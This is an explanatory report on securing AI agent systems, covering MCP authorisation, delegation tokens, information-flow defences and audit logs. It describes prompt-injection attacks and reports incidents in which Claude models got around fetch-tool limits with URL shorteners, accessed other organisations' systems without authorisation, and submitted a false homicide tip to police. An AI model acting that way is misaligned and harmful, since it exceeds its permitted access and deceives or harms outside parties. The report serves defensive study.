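### Five versions of the rules

Anthropic counts the July 2026 specification as MCP's fifth release. The table uses the protocol's change logs for June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, and the history in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*.

| Release | Main changes to authorisation |
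|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirements for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE, and dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Clients find a separate authorisation server and request a token for one named server |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred, with dynamic registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer's name when a response includes it, credentials stay with the authorisation server that issued them, and dynamic registration is deprecated in favour of client metadata documents |

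The June 2025 release made developers' work easier. MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in (Parecki, 2025).

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes introduce no new concepts and that companies with existing OAuth systems already know most of what they need. The release also clarifies how an agent can keep working after its first token expires, and how it can request an extra permission partway through a job without losing the ones it has.

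### How many servers follow the rules

In May 2026, before the latest release, Zhou and colleagues reported on 7,973 live remote servers they had found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, which work like passwords for programs.

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the share of valuable systems left open is lower than 40.55%. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

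The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers, and every one had at least one flaw. These were the most common:

| Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| A client can skip or weaken PKCE | 81 |
| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts an altered return address during login | 28 |

The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

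The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 protected by strict company access controls, which may well be more secure. The result for all 119 servers therefore does not extend to OAuth servers in general. The most common flaw is also close to how open registration normally works, since a server that accepts unknown clients has little basis for judging their return addresses. It is still dangerous because an attacker can register a client, send someone a login link and receive the authorization code if that person approves. The five servers without this flaw each had another flaw.

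Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorisation servers reject any login without PKCE. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would not stop an attacker who registers a malicious client, for the same reason that it fails against the proxy attack. Limiting return addresses and showing them on the consent page would help more.

### Passing on less authority at each step

OAuth works well when a person approves one program's access to one service. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, argues that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once. When developers apply OAuth unchanged to agents, an agent often reuses the employee's own token, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. According to the survey, NIST, the US standards institute, has identified the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as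 an obstacle for businesses.

An agent can use a token that identifies both itself and the employee it acts for, instead of impersonating the employee. Developers can then combine three techniques to limit what each agent in a chain can do.

With token exchange, an agent sends its token to an authorisation server and asks for a new one with fewer permissions. Audience restriction limits each token to the one service named in it. Proof of possession ties a token to a private key. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, and the agent must prove with each request that it holds the private key, for example by signing part of the request, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The ordinary tokens in MCP's login steps are not tied to a key in this way.

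In the earlier order, the supplier's agent asks the haulier's agent to arrange delivery, and the haulier's agent needs the furniture maker's loading bay calendar. For simplicity, the furniture maker's authorisation server issues all three tokens. The names in code style are the standard fields.

| Content | Purchasing agent's token | Supplier's agent's token | Haulier's agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
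| Person represented (`sub`) | The employee | The employee | The employee |
| Agents involved (`act`) | Purchasing agent | Supplier's agent, purchasing agent | Haulier's agent, supplier's agent, purchasing agent |
| Intended recipient (`aud`) | Supplier's agent | Haulier's agent | Loading bay calendar |
| Permissions (`scope`) | Order 200 hinges and book a delivery | Book a delivery | Book one slot on 14 December |
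| Key required (`cnf`) | Purchasing agent's | Supplier's agent's | Haulier's agent's |
| Lifetime | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the permissions in the three tokens, the authorisation server enforces P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃, so no agent can pass on more permissions than it received. The supplier's agent therefore cannot exchange its token for one that lets it order 500 hinges. If it tries to open the calendar with the token it received from the purchasing agent, the calendar rejects the token because it names a different recipient. Someone who finds the haulier's token in a log cannot use it without the haulier's key. The calendar's log shows the whole chain, which would have helped with the loss of identity that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A.

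The tokens would not stop the supplier's agent from booking a delivery slot it does not need. All three tokens would also still be valid if a hidden line in an invoice had led the purchasing agent to request the 200 hinges.

The example would also be hard to set up in practice. OAuth scopes are usually short labels, so "order 200 hinges" needs a more precise format that both companies understand. The furniture maker's authorisation server also has to recognise agents that two other companies run. South concludes that existing systems work well inside one organisation but that chains across organisations remain largely unsolved.

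*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require services to check the whole delegation chain and confirm that no step in it adds permissions. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits instead let an agent add restrictions to a token before passing it on, without contacting the authorisation server. This is faster, but the issuer has less control over where the token goes.

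### A delegation that the user signs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. The user's token is the kind that existing login systems issue. The agent's token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets the agent's permissions and an expiry date. A service can then check that this user gave this agent these permissions.

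The permissions still have to match what the user meant. Under the proposal, a model translates the user's plain-English instruction into precise rules, which the user reviews before ordinary software enforces them. For the hinge order, a rule might allow one order of up to 200 hinges at no more than November's price. This rule would block the order for 2,000, and it comes closest to answering the fourth question in advance.

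South and colleagues concede that users may miss errors in the translation, and that an attacker may use prompt injection to make the model write overly broad rules. They leave tests of the translation to future work. They also recommend fixed limits on which files and services an agent can use.

### Company accounts or portable identities

A company that runs all its own agents can manage them through its identity provider, the system that employees already use to log in. Each agent gets an account with an owner and a limited set of permissions, and administrators delete the account when the company retires the agent. SCIM is a standard for creating and deleting accounts across applications, and South describes a draft extension that would give agents their own account type. Another standard, SPIFFE, automatically gives running programs short-lived credentials, so developers don't have to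 store a permanent key.

These methods require control of the computers where the agents run. The supplier cannot inspect the furniture maker's computers, so it cannot verify the furniture maker's agents this way. Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems for agents, but South found in October 2025 that different vendors' systems worked together only to a limited extent.

Decentralised designs try to give an agent an identity it can take anywhere. They often combine decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the agent stores and presents itself. For example, a trade association could sign a credential confirming that the furniture maker is a member, and the supplier could check the signature without contacting the furniture maker's identity provider. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds a naming service that helps agents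 find each other. South and colleagues point out that established login systems have well-tested software for renewing, revoking and restricting tokens, which developers would have to rebuild for verifiable credentials. They expect a mixture of the two approaches to be the most practical.

In InterSAGE, one of the more detailed designs, Zou and colleagues give each agent an identity card that records the agent's developer, a hash of its code, its operator and where it runs. An attacker who steals the operator's login still cannot pass off different code as the original, because the registry that signs the card checks the code separately. The card also sets the maximum permissions the agent can ever have. If agent A creates a helper, the helper's permissions must be a subset of A's, and its card must expire no later than A's.

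When agents A and B meet, each proves that it holds the private key for its card. The design then calculates the permissions for their session:

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

S(A) and S(B) are the two agents' maximum permissions, and S(policy) is what B's owner allows A to do. Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent can both send messages and place orders, but only the supplier's agent can read stock levels. If the supplier's policy lets new customers only send messages, the session is limited to messages. A mistake in that policy cannot add a permission that is missing from either agent's card.

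Taken literally, though, the formula would also rule out reading stock levels, even for a trusted customer, because the purchasing agent lacks that permission. People often delegate a task because the other agent can do something theirs cannot, so the design needs a clearer rule for these cases.

InterSAGE is also not fully decentralised, because a Global Agent Registry signs every card. Anyone who stole the registry's main key could create false identities. Several organisations could share the registry, but they would then have to agree on whom to trust. Zou and colleagues report no performance tests, simulated attacks or formal proofs, so their comparison with rival systems rests on their own analysis of the designs. They also exclude prompt injection that makes an agent misuse its legitimate permissions.

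### Withdrawing authority

Suppose the employee cancels the hinge order five minutes after the purchasing agent gets its 60-minute token. If the supplier's agent checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept the token for another 55 minutes. It could instead check every request with the authorisation server, but each check takes time and fails if the server is down.

Revoking access is harder when agents delegate to other agents in a chain. Where agents restrict tokens themselves, the issuer may not know which agents hold copies. To address this, InterSAGE invalidates the cards of every helper below an agent when that agent's card is revoked. However, a company that keeps a local copy of the registry's records would still accept a revoked card until its copy is updated.

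South describes the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets an identity provider quickly notify other services that someone has lost access. Because a notification may arrive late, South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A credential that expires quickly is still weak protection against an agent that can make hundreds of calls in a few seconds, but one that is valid for a single delivery booking limits the damage to that booking.

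Revoking a token does not remove the agent's account. If the furniture maker suspects that an attacker controls the purchasing agent, it also has to delete the account and have its partners remove the agent from their lists of permitted clients. Otherwise the attacker may be able to get a new token.

### What others learn from the tokens

A full record of who delegated what is useful after an incident, but it also reveals information about each company to the others. In the delivery example, the haulier learns which employee ordered the hinges. Over many orders, it could work out who buys for the furniture maker and how often.

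An authorisation server can reduce this by giving each recipient a different pseudonym for the same employee. The haulier and the supplier then cannot easily match their records, but the furniture maker can still look up the employee's real name if something goes wrong.

South and colleagues warn that an identity provider involved in every login can track an agent across all the services it uses. With verifiable credentials, an agent can present a signed statement without involving the provider, and may be able to reveal only the relevant part, such as the firm's membership of a trade association. In InterSAGE, each agent sees all the details on the other's card, and Zou and colleagues leave selective disclosure to future work.

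### An agent from an unknown company

An agent may find a new supplier in a directory while the employee it acts for is away. Neither company has an account with the other or any reason to trust the other's identity provider.

Model Context Protocol lets each authorisation server set its own policy on which clients to accept. The server can accept only clients from approved domains, accept any client with a valid web address, or check the domain's age and reputation. A client metadata document shows that its publisher controls the domain. But a fraudster can register a domain too, so the document is weaker evidence about a new company than about one the furniture maker has dealt with for years.

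Other schemes rely on a third party. Companies can join a federation whose members accept each other's identity providers. The KYAPay protocol puts verified identity details and payment information in one token, so an agent can open an account and pay in a single step. Web Bot Auth lets an agent's platform sign the agent's requests to websites, which identifies the platform but doesn't show that a particular user approved a purchase. In each case, the supplier has to decide whether the federation, the identity checker or the platform does its checks properly.

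The employee can also make the decision. South recommends a standard called CIBA, in which the agent pauses and the authorisation server sends a request to the employee's phone. This suits a first order from a new supplier better than routine purchases, since users soon tire of approving requests. The request should include the supplier's name and web domain, and the exact order. The furniture maker should also look up a new supplier independently before its agent sends any money.

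## Limiting and recording what connected agents do

Because a valid token covers many possible orders, the furniture maker also needs further checks in code outside the model.

### From the server list to the sandbox

As a first check, before any call is made, a host can refuse to connect to any server that is not on a list of permitted servers. This prevents an employee from attaching, for example, a currency converter that nobody has reviewed. But a permitted server can change after it is approved. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* reports that the security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found that 931 of them (37%) changed in six weeks. The Dropbox connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could.

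At that rate, a company with ten typical connectors would have about four to review again every six weeks. Pinning the tool definitions would show which connectors to review, but not where a connector sends data. About two in five of the Claude connectors call other AI services. A list of approved servers also cannot stop hostile text, such as the text in the supplier's invoice, from arriving through a server on the list.

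Calls to remote servers can pass through a gateway. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, by the access control company Permit.io, recommends that the gateway check the MCP headers and the token, then query a separate policy service to determine whether to forward the call. This applies one set of rules to every server and produces one log. But the gateway cannot check traffic that bypasses it, such as messages to a local MCP server or requests that an agent sends to a website through a shell command.

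The policy service decides on one action with particular values. For the ordering tool, its rules might be:

```
place_order:
    deny   unless the supplier is approved
           and the delivery address belongs to the company
    ask    an employee if the total is above 1,000
    allow  otherwise
```

The rules stop an order to an attacker's address, but they allow an unwanted order for 400 hinges if it costs less than 1,000. They also allow several small orders that add up to a large one, unless the service keeps a running total.

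Isolation, such as the currency converter's sandbox, limits the damage when a harmful call passes these checks or never reaches them. However, a fixed list of permitted websites doesn't control what the agent sends to them. Kim, Trampert and colleagues point out in *Flowsh* (2026) that fetching a public web address is usually acceptable, unless the address itself contains confidential data. A filter must also check where an address finally leads. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

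Isolation can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run would reveal this kind of mistake.

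An employee can decide the cases that the rules leave open. Since people can carefully review only a limited number of requests, researchers have looked for ways to use code to decide more of them automatically.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a model combines several inputs, the output is untrusted if any input was, and only parties who may read all the inputs may read the output.

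This would stop the supplier's hidden request for its rivals' prices. The furniture maker and Hinge Works may both read Hinge Works' invoice, while the furniture maker and a rival supplier may read the rival's invoice. A message based on both has these permitted readers:

{furniture maker, Hinge Works} ∩ {furniture maker, rival} = {furniture maker}

Hinge Works is not in the result, so the code blocks the message. Nobody has to recognise the hidden instruction.

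Strict integrity rules have the same drawback as Willison and Bista's: once the model has read an invoice, they also block the order the employee wanted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written in a restricted form of Python, without reading any outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from that text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks the source and permitted readers of every value, and applies the company's policies before each tool call. A simplified plan for the hinges might be:

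```
invoice = get_invoice("Hinge Works", "2026-11")
old     = extract(invoice, ["quantity", "price"])   # quarantined model
quote   = get_quote("Hinge Works", old.quantity)
if quote.price <= old.price:
    place_order("Hinge Works", old.quantity)
```

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step that fetches other invoices, but it can still change the extracted values. If it raises `old.price`, the agent will accept a higher quote, so the company still needs a policy on prices and quantities. CaMeL also treats the tool descriptions as trusted input, so a poisoned description could corrupt the plan itself.

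#### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that giving every agent its own CaMeL protection does not protect the whole system. They asked three such agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent's planner never read the instruction, but its plan put the summary into a message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. That planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

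The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The receiving planner reads the instruction, while outside data travels separately as variables it cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested five models, with 949 attacks per model and setting, and measured usefulness on 112 industrial maintenance tasks.

| Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
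|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Change in task completion, all five models | n/a | −21.6 points | about −25 points |
| Change in task completion, two strongest models | n/a | −13.4 points | about −14 points |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for most of the 12.9%. Without any defence, none of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. For the strongest models, then, the defence mainly helps against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, and it loses about one task in seven. Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If the archive returned two invoices for November, for example, the hinge plan would have no step for asking which one to use.

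The protection has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of information flow in agents, found cases where CaMeL's interpreter labels a value as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Multi-CaMeL also requires every agent to run the same kind of interpreter, which the furniture maker cannot impose on its supplier. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that checks data before release, likewise does not control what a recipient does after delivery.

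#### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests, which found losses of up to 30% in task completion, were unfair to these defences. The tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve its risky actions. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the labels and policies into account when it plans, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier information-flow system.

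Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document as trustworthy. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving each task separately, but then vouches for the whole email, including any hidden text.

Kim and colleagues applied information-flow control to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict. Their system, Flowsh, runs a command and records which files and websites it reads. It keeps file changes in a separate layer until they pass the policy or the user approves them. Network requests cannot be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it.

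The baseline was a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively, so the abstract's claim of "preserving utility" is somewhat overstated. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 prompt injection attacks succeeded.

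Other systems change when or where the checks happen. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. They can enforce a rule such as "approval must always come before an order" without wasting work on a plan that would fail halfway. However, they simplify how loops are checked, which may cause some safe plans to be rejected. *APPA* (2026) puts information-flow checks into ordinary agent loops and protocol gateways, and works out permitted ways to continue after a check blocks an action.

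### What a person sees before approving

Users approve about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate, according to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but after approving many of them, users can easily approve a harmful one out of habit.

Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge an agent's request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine because the problem lies in an earlier step.

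The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, using one of four displays.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact values, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
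| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half the requests were unsafe, which may have kept people more alert than they would be at work. Even so, with the best display they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

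The same tracking system worked better when it blocked actions automatically. It cut completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another, while each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But the system depends on good records. When some were missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

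#### When the approved action is not the one that runs

An agent can also describe its action misleadingly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a report to the user's boss without mentioning that it has added an attacker as a hidden recipient.

In other cases, the action changes after approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop. They could test for this problem in eight, and in four of those, other code or a stored conversation could alter a call after a person had approved it. They also cite 2026 reports of released products that executed a different call from the one approved, and of a file shortcut that led to a different location from the one shown in the dialog.

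Sometimes an agent acts without any person's approval. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that Anthropic's Chrome extension did not check whether a click came from the user. According to The Next Web, another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail.

A possible remedy comes from European payment rules, which tie a customer's approval to the exact amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that similarly ties a user's approval to the exact tool call. It creates the approval request from the call itself, labels the agent's explanation as untrusted, and has the user's phone sign a hash of the call. It then executes only the stored call. For the hinges, the employee would approve the exact supplier, quantity, price and address, and changing any of them would require a new approval.

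When 15 language models acted as approvers, showing them the real call raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so these figures do not predict how well an employee would do. An attacker who sent many requests to a simulated person still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, so the number of requests also needs a limit. None of the seven runtimes tested for this limited the number of requests.

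### A record of one delegated action

If the wrong hinges arrive, the furniture maker needs to find out what happened without relying on the agent's account. A useful record of the order would contain at least the following.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The employee, acting for the furniture maker | Identifies whose authority the agent used |
| Agent and version | PurchasingAgent 1.0, its model version and a hash of its instructions | Lets investigators repeat the run |
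| Tool definition | `place_order` and a hash of its description and input schema | Reveals a changed definition |
| Arguments | Hinge Works, 200 hinges, factory address | Gives the exact action |
| Authority | Token ID, permission, policy version and any approval | Explains why the checks allowed it |
| Result | Order number and time of acceptance | Separates a completed order from an attempt |
| Trace identifier | A random ID shared with the invoice lookup | Connects the order to earlier steps |

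The record should contain the token's ID but never the token itself, which a thief could use. The gateway or host should write one entry before the call and another after it. If the connection breaks between the two entries, the result is "unknown", so staff should check with the supplier before ordering again.

The record should also list what the model had read before the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". An order for 2,000 hinges looks normal until an investigator sees that the model had just read an invoice with a hidden instruction.

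#### Where the trace stops

W3C Trace Context is a web standard for connecting records from different programs. Each job gets a random trace ID, and each step gets its own ID and the ID of the step that caused it. MCP's July revision formally specifies how to pass these IDs on. The purchasing agent can include them in a request's `_meta` field, and the archive server can record its work under the same trace ID and pass that ID to its database. Staff can then search for the trace ID to find the records of the whole lookup.

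The agent can also send the trace ID to the supplier, but the supplier may ignore it or start a new trace. Even if the supplier keeps the ID, its records stay on its own computers. The furniture maker's trace therefore ends with the request to the supplier and the reply, and the furniture maker may never learn that a haulier's agent was involved. The furniture maker can record the A2A task ID, which both companies have, and agree in the contract that the supplier will keep its records and share them after an incident.

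Anyone who has seen a trace ID can copy it, so a shared ID does not prove that two records belong together. Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save storage, so a company needs a separate, complete record of actions such as orders and payments.

#### Keeping records private and intact

A full record reveals prices, employees' purchases and perhaps the contents of private documents. The company can keep the sensitive values in a separate encrypted store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date, and put only a hash of them in the main log. With an ordinary hash, someone could recover a value such as "200 hinges" by hashing every likely quantity and looking for a match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this.

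To make tampering visible, each log entry can include the hash of the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes entry 5 in the log, its hash h₅ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate all these hashes. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a system that the log's administrators cannot alter. The agent should also have no permission to edit the log.

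In a dispute with the supplier, the furniture maker may also need to prove that its employee approved the order. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten runtimes produced an approval record an outsider could verify. A code made with a shared secret key is weak evidence, because everyone who can check it can also forge it. A signature from the employee's phone avoids this problem, although it doesn't prove that the screen displayed the order correctly.

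### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

Complete records are of little use if nobody examines them. In a test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a false report of seeing someone near the scene, and the police system marked it as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

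Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A fixed rule that held every form submission for review would have stopped the false tip without relying on the model to judge what was destructive. An alert for the first submission to any new website could have shortened the delay.

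Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier looks for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. The police tip doesn't fit either case well, because the test deliberately gave the model internet access.

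Searching old logs has similar limits. After the earlier security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, and only then identified an incident in it from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Choosing which transcripts to search would have been easier if each record had included the network access the model actually had.

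### Advice from OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, both offer guidance on agents. Nikolaou and colleagues note that in 2025 OWASP's generative AI project ranked prompt injection as the most significant risk for agent applications. That ranking helps companies decide what to defend against first, and it is a reason to put effort into limits that still work after an injection succeeds.

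The Coalition's white paper on MCP covers a specific protocol, so it is more useful for configuring a gateway or a log, but it also goes out of date faster. imolloy's *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28* lists the changes the paper needs after MCP's redesign, which include replacing its guidance on sessions, adding the privacy risks of shared caches, and covering the new routing headers and trace identifiers. It also notes that MCP has deprecated its own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing standard, or a program's error output. A company that follows the older text could spend effort protecting session IDs that new connections no longer use, and overlook its shared caches.

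## Who writes the protocol standards

The furniture maker can set its own approval rules and keep its own logs, but it can't decide what its suppliers' software checks. For those checks, it depends on the protocols' rules and the people who write them. For example, MCP's issuer check, which requires a client to confirm the authorisation server's name during a login, took about four months to go from proposal to release.

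### How the issuer check became a rule

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the check as a defence against mix-up attacks. OAuth already had two such defences. The response can name the issuer, or the client can use a separate return address for each authorisation server. The second doesn't suit MCP's client metadata documents, because a fixed file cannot list an address for every server a client might connect to. Lauber also decided against inventing a field just for MCP, because *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, had already defined one.

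The proposal then went through these steps:

1. Lauber submitted it on 25 March 2026 as a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the document MCP requires for any change to its protocol. Members of a working group on mix-up attacks reviewed it.
2. Paul Carleton, one of MCP's Core Maintainers, sponsored it. A sponsor requests changes, tracks the proposal's status and presents it for a decision.
3. The Core Maintainers, who direct the project, accepted it on 5 May.
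4. The new text entered the draft specification on 17 May. Developers had written working versions for MCP's Go and TypeScript libraries.
5. The maintainers froze the draft on 21 May, which gave developers of libraries and clients ten weeks to test it before the release on 28 July.

The procedure has since become stricter. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal normally needs a working group to sponsor it, and it goes dormant if it has no sponsor after 180 days. The author also needs a working prototype.

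New releases of the Model Context Protocol are now planned every six months, starting on 30 March 2027. Accepted proposals must be complete two and a half months before each release, so a security rule that misses the mid-January deadline will probably have to wait until September. Developers can still fix a coding flaw in a library at any time.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Specifications use these three words to show how far a developer is free to choose.

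| Word | Meaning | Example from MCP's July 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | A program that does otherwise breaks the specification | A client checks the issuer's name if the response includes one |
| SHOULD | A developer may do otherwise for a good reason | An authorisation server includes its name in the response |
| MAY | The developer is free to choose | A client asks what a server supports before its first request |

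A client that meets its MUST requirement can still be vulnerable to a mix-up attack, because it has nothing to compare if the honest authorisation server omits its name.

The Go and TypeScript versions reject a response without a name only if the expected server has advertised that it sends one. In a mix-up attack, the expected server is the malicious one, which can avoid the check by not advertising that it sends a name.

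Lauber chose SHOULD because many existing authorisation servers might not send the name yet. Requiring clients to reject every response without it would have locked users out of the services behind those servers. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers expect to introduce that requirement in a future version and have told operators to start sending the name now.

The maintainers cannot stop someone from running a program that ignores a requirement marked MUST, but other programs can reject its messages. MCP servers, for example, reject requests whose headers and body don't match.

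### Who can block a change to MCP

MCP has six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers, who belong to the same group and vote on proposals every two weeks. According to Model Context Protocol, either Lead Maintainer can veto any decision, and the Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only they can propose changes to these governance rules. Changes need the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP legally belongs to.

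Membership belongs to individuals, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role, and no company has a reserved seat. But both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) and Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026). So do at least two of the other six, Peter Alexander (Model Context Protocol, *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*) and Carleton (Nalley, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026).

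Anthropic's employees therefore hold at least half the votes and both vetoes. The appointment of Clare Liguori from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Builder Daily calls "a meaningful neutrality signal", adds another company's perspective but doesn't limit the vetoes. MCP's open licence is a stronger check on Anthropic because it lets anyone publish a competing version. Competing would be difficult, though, because the new version's supporters would have to persuade the makers of hosts and servers to switch.

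### The Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic no longer owns MCP. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and Anthropic contributed MCP to it. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed founding projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). OpenAI describes the AAIF as a "directed fund" under the Linux Foundation, meaning it has its own budget and board within the larger organisation.

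It has grown from fewer than 40 members to 305 as of October 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Members pay for different levels of influence. The Agentic AI Foundation charges companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation these dues:

| Level | Dues | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
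| Gold | $200,000 | A say in electing shared board seats |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Working groups and committee nominations |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote |

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho called this "a pay for access model" in a mailing list discussion at the web standards body W3C (Cornejo, 2025, *Re: Agentic AI Foundation*). The criticism is fair for the board, which sets the foundation's strategy, and for its Technical Committee, which reviews new projects and has one member from each Platinum company. It is less fair for MCP's rules, because anyone can propose a change without paying and a Platinum company gets no vote on the proposal.

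### A2A's committee

Companies hold the votes in A2A. As of March 2026, its Technical Steering Committee had one employee each from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company chooses its own representative, and nobody has a veto like that of MCP's Lead Maintainers. Decisions require half the committee to be present and a majority of those present to agree, so three companies can pass a change if only four attend.

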